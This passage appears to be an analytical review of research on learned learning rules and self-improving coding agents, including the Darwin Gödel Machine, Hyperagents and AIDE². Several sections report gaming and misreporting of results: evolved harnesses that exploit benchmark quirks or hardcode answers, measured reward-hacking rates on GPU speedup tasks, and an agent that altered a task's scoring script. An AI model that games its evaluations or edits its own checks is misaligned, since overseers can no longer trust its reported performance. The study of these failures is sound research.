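The researchers trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86, an average over the middle half of its results, and beat earlier hand-designed rules on these games. Disco57 also worked on games it had not trained on. A second version, Disco103, trained on 103 games and did better. Oh and colleagues report that their rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several benchmarks, and that adding more varied games improved the result.

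This is a strong result for machine-made learning rules, but it is not recursive self-improvement, because the outer procedure that calculates the meta-gradient is fixed. When the search ends, the researchers freeze the discovered rule and use it to train new agents. To find another rule, they would have to start again with the same outer procedure, so the search improves how agents learn without improving how the system finds learning rules.

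In *MMLA-RSI*, Zou and Donz (2026) specify a system in which the current update rule trains the part that proposes the next update rule. They have not yet tested whether this leads to a series of useful improvements.

Later tests of Disco103 have had mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared it with DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015, on six games. Disco103 scored higher on two. It averaged 874 points against DQN's 409 on Q*bert, but 94 against 188 on Lunar Lander. The agents in this test were much smaller than those used by Oh and colleagues and had far less time to learn, so the test does not contradict the original results, but it does show that the discovered rule is not better under all conditions.

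Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with its partner's original version, the score was 0.12 lower than at the start, so by this measure the agent's own skill had declined. In a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, Disco103 agents scored 9.96, while agents trained by a standard hand-designed method scored 2.99. Luo and Li call some of their findings "laws", which is too strong for results from a few simulated tasks.

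### Training tasks, cost and objective

A learned rule depends on the tasks in its outer loop. Gaspard also trained a new rule on 16 games generated by random neural networks. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games he tried, but did worse than DQN on all six human-designed games among them. He suggests that the generated games may have been too similar, the training too short, or both. The optimizers in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), trained on four tiny image tasks, also generalised less well to networks of other sizes than strong hand-designed optimizers did.

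Training on more tasks takes more computing, since the outer loop has to run at least part of the inner loop to test whether a change helped. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO, a learned optimizer trained on thousands of tasks, needed 4,000 months on Google's TPU chips, about ten times the computing used to train the language model GPT-3. If such an optimizer reduced the computing needed for later training runs by 20%, it would have to train 50 models the size of GPT-3 to save as much computing as its own training used. However, VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million weights.

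Celo2, the optimizer designed by Moudgil and colleagues, took only 4.5 hours to train on a single graphics processor, using images of 8 by 8 pixels. It was still competitive with a well-tuned version of Adam on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. This is partly because its network sets only the direction of each step, while a person sets the step size. An earlier version that learned both did not generalise to large models. The optimizer thus became more reliable when people controlled more of the learning rule, whereas recursive self-improvement needs programs to take over more of it.

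A learned rule can also be slow to run. The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) took less than an hour to train, but each training step on a GPT language model took 2.3 times as long as with Adam. It would have to cut the number of steps by more than 57% to save time.

The outer loop also improves only what its objective measures. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimizer trained to reduce the error on a network's training examples did so faster than existing methods, but the resulting networks did poorly on new examples. Training the optimizer to reduce the error on examples held back from training gave better results. Irie and colleagues also warn that a self-referential network's changes are not guaranteed to preserve the objective for which the outer loop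 trained it, since the outer loop trains only the starting weights and the network makes the later changes.

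## Language-model programs that rewrite their own code

A language model only turns text into text. To fix a bug in a large program, it also needs a harness, the code that gives it files, runs the commands it outputs and determines when the task is finished. A harness is an ordinary program, so a model that can edit code can edit the harness it runs in. Researchers have built several systems that repeatedly edit their own harnesses. These systems make their changes in code, which people can read, unlike the weights of a learned optimizer.

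### The self-editing loop

The systems differ in detail, but most repeat four steps:

1. The model reads the code of its present harness, often with records of tasks on which it failed.
2. It proposes a rewrite and makes the change in a copy.
3. The system tests the new version, usually on a set of programming tasks.
4. If the system keeps the new version, that version can make the next proposal.

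A rewrite may change the program's prompts, tools, memory or way of searching for an answer, such as how many attempts it makes. It usually can't change the model's weights, the tests or the rule for choosing which versions to build on. When the weights stay fixed, any gain comes from using the same model differently.

Only the last step makes the loop recursive, and many systems leave it out. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a "proposer" edits the harness of an "executor", the model that attempts the tasks. The proposer may be a separate and stronger model, in which case improving the executor's harness does not improve the proposer. Researchers call this harness evolution, and often discuss it together with self-improvement.

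### An improver that receives its own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early recursive system built around an improver, a program that takes some code, a way of scoring it and access to a language model, and returns better code. The first improver, written by people, prompts the model for several new versions of the code and returns the one with the highest score.

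An improver is itself code, so STOP gives each improver its own code to work on:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the score for improvers. To calculate û, the system lets an improver work on n tasks and averages the scores of the resulting programs:

û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

Each task has a starting program, s, and a scoring function, u. STOP evaluates an improver by the programs it produces, as Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis had proposed for breeding programs. The improver's score is the average of those programs' scores, so an improver that produces one program scoring 80% and another scoring 60% gets 70%.

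In the main experiment, the programs had to learn a hidden rule from examples. The rule selected some of the bits in a ten-bit string and labelled the string according to whether the number of 1s among them was odd. A few of the example labels were wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on new examples of this problem rose over the first three rounds, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. When a model writes a worse improver, the next round starts from that improver, so scores can keep falling.

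Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. The table gives the average score of the programs that each improver produced.

| Task | First improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring distances between grids of text | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
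| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network to cut the most links | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The hidden-rule task without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

While rewriting itself, the improver was given only a general description of how improvers would be scored, not the original task, which may be why its methods carried over to other tasks. Many of these methods were textbook search techniques, such as genetic algorithms and beam search, which keeps several of the best candidates at each stage. Descriptions of them were presumably in GPT-4's training data. But Zelikman and colleagues report that GPT-4 also proposed some techniques for organising calls to a language model that researchers published only after its training data ended.

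These results show that the later improver was better at improving task programs, but not that it was better at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues warn that one need not follow from the other. They also say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose a task closer to self-revision. Their system improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run software. A key assumption is that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing itself.

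The system starts with a simple agent that has two tools. One runs commands and the other views or replaces whole files. New versions go into an archive. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, and the parent creates one child as follows:

1. The parent examines the logs of its attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a feature that might help.
2. The system gives this proposal back to the parent as a programming task.
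3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent therefore doesn't have to beat its parent to survive. Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. If a simplified rule divided the score by one plus the number of children, an agent that scores 50% and has four children would get a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has no children would get 0.30, making it three times as likely to be chosen.

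The best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

Testing is expensive, so the system tests each new agent in stages. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from Python projects that people have checked are solvable. Each agent first attempts 10 of these problems and, if it can still edit code, another 50. Only agents that solve more than 40% of these 60 problems and rank among the top two in the archive attempt more, for a total of 200.

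After 80 rounds, the best agent was much better than the first. Polyglot, the second benchmark, has tasks in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, selected tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The gain on Polyglot was 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used during the run but 16.5 on the full benchmark. Some shrinkage is expected, because a score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points and the highest of many noisy scores is probably due partly to luck.

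The most useful rewrites were fairly ordinary engineering. The agent learned to view selected lines and replace particular strings instead of handling only whole files. It also began to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and use another model call to choose the best result.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Ren and colleagues later ran the system with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This took 43 hours, 810 task evaluations, and about 2.9 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. They estimated the cost at $45.

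### Which parts of the design mattered?

Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the system that each lacked one part. In one, the original agent made every change, while the archive and testing stayed the same. Scores rose in the early rounds, then levelled off well below those of the full system. In another, each agent was built from the latest working one, with no archive to return to. A bad rewrite then became the starting point for everything after it, and the system made very little progress on SWE-bench.

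A third version kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on the Polyglot tasks, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the full system. SICA, a self-improving coding agent by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues, also modifies the best agent each time. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it solves coding problems and edits its own code. Gödel Agent also uses one system for both jobs, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its tasks do not always exercise the skills needed for self-modification.

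About 10 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench depended on how the system chose parents. The agents can't change this selection rule or how the archive is managed. The researchers also wrote the procedure that turns a parent's logs into an instruction, whereas the later Hyperagents can edit their version of it.

Zhang and colleagues also put different language models into the finished harnesses. On SWE-bench, the harness evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped two other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, and o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. The result on Polyglot was quite different:

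| Language model on Polyglot | First harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, used for testing during the run | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but a gain of little more than one point is weak support. Most of the Polyglot rewrites seem to have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the other two models did not have. Replacing o3-mini with either of those models in the first harness raised the score more than the 80 rounds of rewriting did.

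Transfer between benchmarks is better evidence of general improvement. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having seen any of its tasks, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. Evolving on Polyglot produced a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

### Rewriting without benchmark scores

Most of the work in the Darwin Gödel Machine is testing. The coding agent that Ren and colleagues built avoids this by reading its candidate changes and combining compatible ones. For example, it combined a change that let the agent read a command's complete output with another that reported whether the command had failed. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it used about 80 million tokens and cost $8 to run, less than a fifth as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

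Scores on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks had guided the evolution of the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Ren and colleagues also tested all three finished agents on two benchmarks that were not used to develop any of them.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
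| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Ren and colleagues | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two systems guided by scores gained more than 26 points on the tasks they had practised on and almost nothing elsewhere. This looks like overfitting, in which a program learns the peculiarities of its test. In an additional experiment that also suggests overfitting, the system built by Ren and colleagues chose the best of seven changes by testing each one on 30 of the Pro tasks. It then did better on Pro, at 91.7%, but worse on the other two benchmarks.

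Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, though. Ren and colleagues evolved their agent without using Pro scores, yet it too gained far more on Pro than on the other tests. The starting harness may have had faults that mattered more on the Pro tasks.

With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, evolving without scores was a clearer disadvantage on Pro, where the agent reached 45.6% and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0%. The agent again did better on the other two benchmarks. Each rival system had only one run with this model, so small differences mean little.

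### What if the program just tries again?

Testing 80 versions of a harness takes a lot of computation. The same computation could instead be used to run the original program several times on each task and choose the best attempt. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used three language models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and allowed each method five attempts or rounds.

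The table gives average scores across the models. In the first column, the program had to judge its own work. In the second, it could run the benchmark's tests after each attempt, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
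| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Five rounds of harness evolution across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Five attempts, rewriting the harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution came last of the four methods in both columns. Without tests, it did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. With tests, a single attempt with the evolved harness averaged 69.7%, barely above the original harness's score, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from having five attempts.

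An evolved harness might still be worthwhile if people could reuse it on new tasks, because they would need to run the search only once. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving harnesses on 45 tasks, using 10 others to select the best ones, and running those on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

They suspect that a better harness can't help much on Terminal-Bench, because current models already solve most of the tasks and many tasks need only a simple tool for running commands. So they turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Here the agent could rewrite its own memory, instructions and tools while it played. This raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, for the same number of moves. Among other things, the agents wrote tools that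 compared successive images of the game.

Of these tests, the games come closest to a program that improves itself as it works, and they gave the best results for rewriting. About half of the gain with Claude Opus 4.8 came from changes to memory alone, which may be nearer to taking good notes than to learning in a new way. Wang and colleagues judged each harness on the game the agent wrote it for, so the scores don't show whether the tools would help with another game.

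Neither experiment tested the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the Terminal-Bench runs, Wang and colleagues used a harness-evolution system called AHE, with a small budget and no archive of earlier versions to branch from. A longer search might do better. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also learned to make several attempts and choose among them, so extra computing alone might have produced some of its gain on SWE-bench.

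### Dividing up the gain

Ding and colleagues worked out a way to measure such contributions. They compare the original and evolved harnesses with two further versions. One is the original harness with as much computing per task as the evolved one uses. The other is the evolved harness with any shortcuts removed that exploit quirks of the benchmark. If S is the score, the gain has three parts:

- extra computing = S(original with more computing) − S(original)
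- overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved without shortcuts)
- remainder = S(evolved without shortcuts) − S(original with more computing)

Suppose evolving a harness raises its score from 40% to 70%. If the original harness reaches 45% with more computing, and the evolved harness falls to 55% without its shortcuts, then 5 points of the 30-point gain come from computing, 15 from overfitting, and the remaining 10 from something else.

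Ding and colleagues applied this analysis to three harness-evolution systems and 11 language models, in 25 combinations of system, model and benchmark. Performance improved by a statistically significant amount in 21 of these combinations. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain in those 21, and extra computing for 14%. The remaining third or so is an upper limit on real improvement, because the analysis may have missed some shortcuts.

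Some of the shortcuts were blatant. On a mathematics test, 21 of the 35 practice questions included an option saying that one of the other answers was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This option was right every time it appeared, and all three systems learned to choose it. In a simulated household, one harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every practice task without calling its language model. The proposer had written out where objects were likely to be and what to do with them. The harness also did almost perfectly on the held-out test tasks, because they followed the same patterns.

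Results were better for coding. On SWE-bench, more than half of every significant gain remained after accounting for overfitting and extra computing. But two of the evolved harnesses did worse than the original on new tasks, even though Ding and colleagues had found neither overfitting nor extra computing in them. Some changes probably passed by luck because the practice sets were small.

Even when an improvement is real, recursion may not have caused it. In most of these experiments, a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the changes for a weaker model, and the agent's own harness did not improve.

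The first rewrite in any run can't benefit from recursion, because the original agent writes it. Ren and colleagues traced one run of their system and found that the agent solved 36 of the 60 Pro tasks at the start, 49 after the first accepted update and 52 at the end. About four-fifths of the gain came before an improved agent had made any changes. The first update combined seven changes, and six of them would each have raised the score to between 77% and 83% on their own. The starting agent apparently had obvious faults that a capable model could fix in one update.

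In a run from a stronger starting point, Ren and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 an established harness, mini-swe-agent, which solved 43 of the 60 tasks. The first accepted update raised the total by only one, and five more updates brought it to 50. Recursion could have contributed to these later gains, but so could continued searching by an editor no better than the first. None of the seven variants that Ren and colleagues compared with their main system kept the original agent as the editor throughout.

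Zhang and colleagues did run that comparison, and it is the best evidence here that recursion helped. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made every change, but it continued when the improved agents made them. Better editing tools are a plausible reason, since an agent that can replace a single line is less likely to damage a large file than one that has to rewrite it all. The two versions made the same number of changes but did not necessarily use the same amount of computing. An agent that has learned to make several attempts at a coding task may do the same when it edits itself, so its edits could be better because it uses more computing on each one.

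## Testing whether the improver itself gets better

A program's task score can keep rising even if the improver that modifies it never gets better, as long as the improver keeps finding useful changes. The score can also stay flat while the improver is getting better, if the remaining improvements are hard enough to find.

Self-editing systems, such as Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, tend to choose which version to build on by its task score. A later paper, "Huxley-Gödel Machine", tested how well a version's score predicts the performance of the versions built from it.

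### Judging a version by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judge a version by its clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The quantity they want is the expected score of the best agent in a version's clade when the search ends. Nobody can know this in advance, so the system estimates it from the results so far:

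estimate for a version = tests passed by its whole clade / tests taken by its whole clade

Suppose version A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 4 and 5, so its clade passes 15 of 30, or 50%. Version B passes only 4 of 10, but its two children pass 7 each, so its clade passes 60%. A system that selects versions by their own scores would build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B.

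The system makes this choice partly at random. For each version, it draws a number from a range that fits the clade's record, then picks the version with the highest number. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so its version is occasionally picked. The system also tests one version on one task at a time, and creates a new version only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. After 800 tests, this rule allows about 55 versions, averaging about 15 tests each.

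After each search, Wang and colleagues compared the prediction for each version with the best score among its descendants, not counting the version's own score. When calculating their own estimate, they also left out the branch containing the best descendant, since otherwise the estimate would have included the score it was meant to predict. The table gives the correlations, with more weight on predictions based on more tests. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no relation.

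| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Task score, as used by SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Task score, as used by the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Results of the whole clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that each prediction accounts for, which is between about 8% and 20% for task scores. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's lead is much smaller on SWE-bench (0.51, against 0.44 and 0.41) and larger on Polyglot.

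Task score is therefore a poor guide to which version to build on. It is harder to judge how much coding skill and self-improvement skill differ, because noise must account for part of the correlation's weakness. A score from 10 tests has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so it would predict the descendants' results badly even if the two skills were identical. The models also differed in the SWE-bench runs, where agents used GPT-5 to edit code but the weaker GPT-5 mini to attempt the tasks.

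The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started from the same agent and ran 800 tests. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved from 40.0% to 56.7% using 517 hours of processor time. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, two tasks fewer, and used 1,231 hours. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5% and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 27.1%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with exact values for clades could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent's score matters and that searching for proofs uses none of the budget. The computation needed to find proofs is the main obstacle to building a Gödel machine, so the theorem supports using clade values to guide decisions more than it supports the method of estimating them.

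Even an exact value would not isolate a version's skill as an improver, because the clade's record also reflects abilities passed down from that version. A child inherits nearly all of its parent's code, so if a version has good tools for attempting tasks, its descendants will have them too and will score well even if every later edit is useless.

### Same program, same budget, same tasks

To separate the two, an experimenter can run the comparison that *Who Improves the Robot?* proposes, giving an old and a new improver the same program to work on. Let G(I, P) be the gain in score from a starting program P to the best program that improver I makes from it within a fixed budget, measured on tasks that neither improver has used. The new improver is better, for this program and budget, if

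G(new, P) − G(old, P) > 0

Suppose the old improver raises a program's score from 40% to 60%, and the new one then raises it from 60% to 70%. The new improver added half as many points, but it started with a program that was harder to improve. Running the new improver on the original program allows a fair comparison. If it raises the score from 40% to 75%, it is the better improver. If it reaches only 60%, it is no better than the old one, and the extra 10 points came from continuing the search.

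Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, says a system has positive recursive gain if it helps build a successor that needs less work for an improvement of similar size, or that achieves more with equal resources and information. He calls the process recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems, so one successful comparison would show only one step. He also points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while comparable improvements take more and more work, because more people and machines contribute. An experimenter therefore has to compare systems on a fixed budget of computing or money.

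An improver may work on an ordinary task program or on another improver. It may do well with task programs but badly with improvers, as Zelikman and colleagues warned about STOP, so improvers need to be compared separately on each kind of program.

### Hyperagents on an unfamiliar task

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues explain that the Darwin Gödel Machine's approach may fail outside programming because an agent that learns to write better poetry, for example, does not thereby learn to edit its own code. Their alternative combines a task agent, which does the task, with a meta agent, which can edit the code of both. The first meta agent had only a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

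The system ran for 100 rounds on two tasks together. In paper review, the task agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the robot task, it wrote a reward function that a learning program used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but the final test was to get the robot's body as high as possible, which jumping does better than standing tall. The table shows the median test scores over five runs.

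| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent can edit itself | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The paper-review column exaggerates the difference because the first agent scored 0.0 for not giving its answers in the required format. A system that never fixed this fault stayed at zero however well its language model could judge papers. The robot column is more informative. Zhang and colleagues calculate a 95% interval for each median by resampling the runs, and with only five runs such an interval normally spans the lowest to the highest result. The intervals are 0.355 to 0.436 with an editable meta agent and 0.180 to 0.348 with a fixed one, so every run with an editable meta agent apparently beat every run with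 a fixed one.

Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k, to test the improver separately. A meta agent starts from a given task agent and makes up to k new ones, each based on the original or one of its descendants. The meta agent can't change during the test. The new agent that ​does best on a validation set is selected, and imp@k is its test score minus the original's. This difference is G(I, P) with a budget of k attempts.

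They set k to 50 and chose a task that had played no part in the earlier runs, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems as human experts would. From each of the five earlier runs, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most on it, giving less weight to gains that took many generations. They then combined old and new parts:

| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
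|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| First | Transferred | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Transferred | First | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The test requires comparing the first and third rows, which have the same starting program, tasks and number of attempts and differ only in the improver. If the intervals give the lowest and highest results, the worst run with a transferred meta agent gained 0.550 and the best with the first meta agent gained 0.130. If the improvers were equally good, every run with a transferred meta agent would beat every run with the first one in only 1 in 252 experiments of this size, on average.

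Agents transferred from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on mathematics grading, although they came from runs that had done well on the paper-reviewing and robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the hyperagents' advantage to record-keeping that the meta agents had written for themselves, which is useful whatever the task. One piece of code logged scores and calculated trends. Another stored notes, for example that version 55 had reviewed papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced at 61%, and that the next version should combine them.

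### How much did the transferred improver gain?

Much of the 0.620 gain may come from fixing one fault. The first task agent scored 0.0 on mathematics grading because, as on paper review, its answers were in the wrong format. An improver gains nothing until it repairs the format, however good its other changes are, and then it gains a lot at once. The wide interval in the second row fits this explanation. The first meta agent usually made almost no progress with a transferred task agent, but in at least one run it seems to have gained 0.560.

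The first agent's disadvantage also shrank with time. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, this time letting the meta agents keep editing themselves. Runs that started from the transferred hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started from the first agent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small lead can still matter because improvements get harder at higher scores. That is true, but with five runs on each side, the lead could easily be due to chance. The earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised the level the system could eventually reach.

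It is easier to judge what the improver can add when the starting program already works. Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred meta agent ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader designed by people, which had no broken format to repair. Over 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark rose 4 percentage points, from 0.561 to 0.601, and the average error fell only from 0.178 to 0.175.

The budget in imp@50 is also measured in attempts rather than computation. A meta agent that reads its notes and compares past scores before each edit may use more computation per attempt than one that edits straight away. Some of its advantage might disappear if both had the same token budget.

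### Grading a research agent

AIDE², which the company Weco AI presented in September 2026, fixes the budget in dollars. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent repeatedly edits code to improve a measurable result, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent.

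A research agent improves task programs, and its grade measures how well it does this. On each task, every version of the agent starts with the same code and can spend the same amount on tokens and on running its solutions, so a better grade can't come simply from spending more. The agent sees a public score as it works. The system then scores the agent's chosen solution on private data and averages these scores over all tasks to get the grade.

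One eight-day run produced 99 proposed rewrites. The system accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

Srikanth and colleagues offer the series of accepted rewrites as evidence of a sustained trend, but the number of them says little. The system accepts a rewrite whenever its grade is the highest so far, and noise alone will set new records. If all 100 versions were equally good and their grades differed only by chance, the expected number of acceptances would be

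1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the average over the three runs was 4.3.

Results on other tasks are much better evidence that the agent improved. Srikanth and colleagues tested the versions from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks that had not influenced the run, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. Both versions beat the starting agent on all four, and version 85 matched or beat the human-built agent. The weather task was unlike anything in the run. The two evolved versions found nearly the same improvement to the forecasting program every time, while the starting agent and the human-built one each found something comparable in at most one run out of three. However, later versions were not always better, since version 47 beat version 85 on machine-learning competitions and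 weather forecasting.

Most of the changes concern how the agent spends its budget. The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. Version 85 divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious editing and aggressive rewriting, and every five steps it tries its best solution under a different strategy. It also replaces the history with a short summary. This made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left more money for other attempts.

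Some of the changes did not improve the search. Version 85 includes a rule meant to avoid picking a solution that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution was picked. The agent also fixed one task's scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired this fault rather than exploiting it, but the repair may still have raised the grade on that task without making the agent better at research.

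They also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors, seeing only how fast each one ran by itself. The experimenters then used the programs in the training of real networks to measure how much of the speedup remained. Out of 38 cases, the starting agent hacked the reward in about 21 (55%), version 47 in about 15 (39%), version 85 in about 12 (32%), and the human-built agent in about 15 (39%). The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, since the grade did not reward agents for hacking less, but version 85's lead of three cases over the human-built agent means little.

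### The ignition test

The human-built agent, not any of the discovered agents, proposed all 99 of these rewrites. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the versions it was rewriting ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite changed the program under revision but not the agent that proposed it. Despite the paper's title, the eight-day run was therefore not recursive by the test that Niu and colleagues proposed.

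Srikanth and colleagues addressed this with a separate experiment called the ignition test. They did six new runs of 50 steps each, with version 47 as the program to improve. Version 47 also did the rewriting in three of the runs, and the human-built agent did it in the other three. Each run produces a research agent, so the experiment compares how well the two agents improve an improver.

The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 as the rewriter and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Version 47's average got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and do not claim that either agent is the better rewriter.

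Three runs on each side could hardly have settled the question. Even if all three of version 47's runs had beaten all three of the others, two equally good agents would produce that result one time in 20. The final grades may also have had little room to differ. The eight-day run ended at 0.778, so all of these searches may have been approaching the best grade that this kind of rewriting can reach on these tasks. In that case, speed would be the more useful measure, and halving the number of steps would be a large gain. But with only three runs, one or two lucky early rewrites can produce a difference of 20 steps.

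The human-built agent is also a demanding standard, since it took two years of engineering. Version 47 may be a much better rewriter than the starting agent and still only match the human-built one. To find out whether the lineage had improved, the experimenters would have to give the starting agent the same rewriting job.

### How large would a decisive test have to be?

Experiments have measured one step of the recursion, whether a later improver beats an earlier one at improving task programs from the same starting point. The later improver did so on some tasks in the experiments with each of STOP, the hyperagents and AIDE². Nobody has shown in a comparison of this kind that the later improver is also better at making improvers, or that such gains continue over several generations, as Sunehag's criterion requires. The ignition test directly examined how well improvers make other improvers,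 but it was too small to settle the question.

Srikanth and colleagues say that a conclusive version would be prohibitively expensive, but do not estimate its size. A standard formula gives a rough answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the final scores when the same improver runs repeatedly, and δ the true difference between two improvers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each improver needs about

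16 × (σ/δ)²

runs, or slightly more when the number is very small. Only complete runs count. Ren and colleagues likewise treat a full evolution run as the unit of replication, since everything within a run shares one history. Testing the final agent on a thousand tasks makes its score more precise but still gives only one observation of what the improver can do.

Suppose, for illustration, that the final grades in AIDE² have a standard deviation of 0.01 from run to run. At the pace of the eight-day run, 50 steps take about four days.

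| True difference in final grade | Runs for each improver | Machine time for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 1 month |
| 0.01 | 16 | 4 months |
| 0.005 | 64 | 17 months |
| 0.002 | 400 | nearly 9 years |

The last row shows the difference observed in the ignition test. The runs can be done in parallel, so cost is a bigger obstacle than time.

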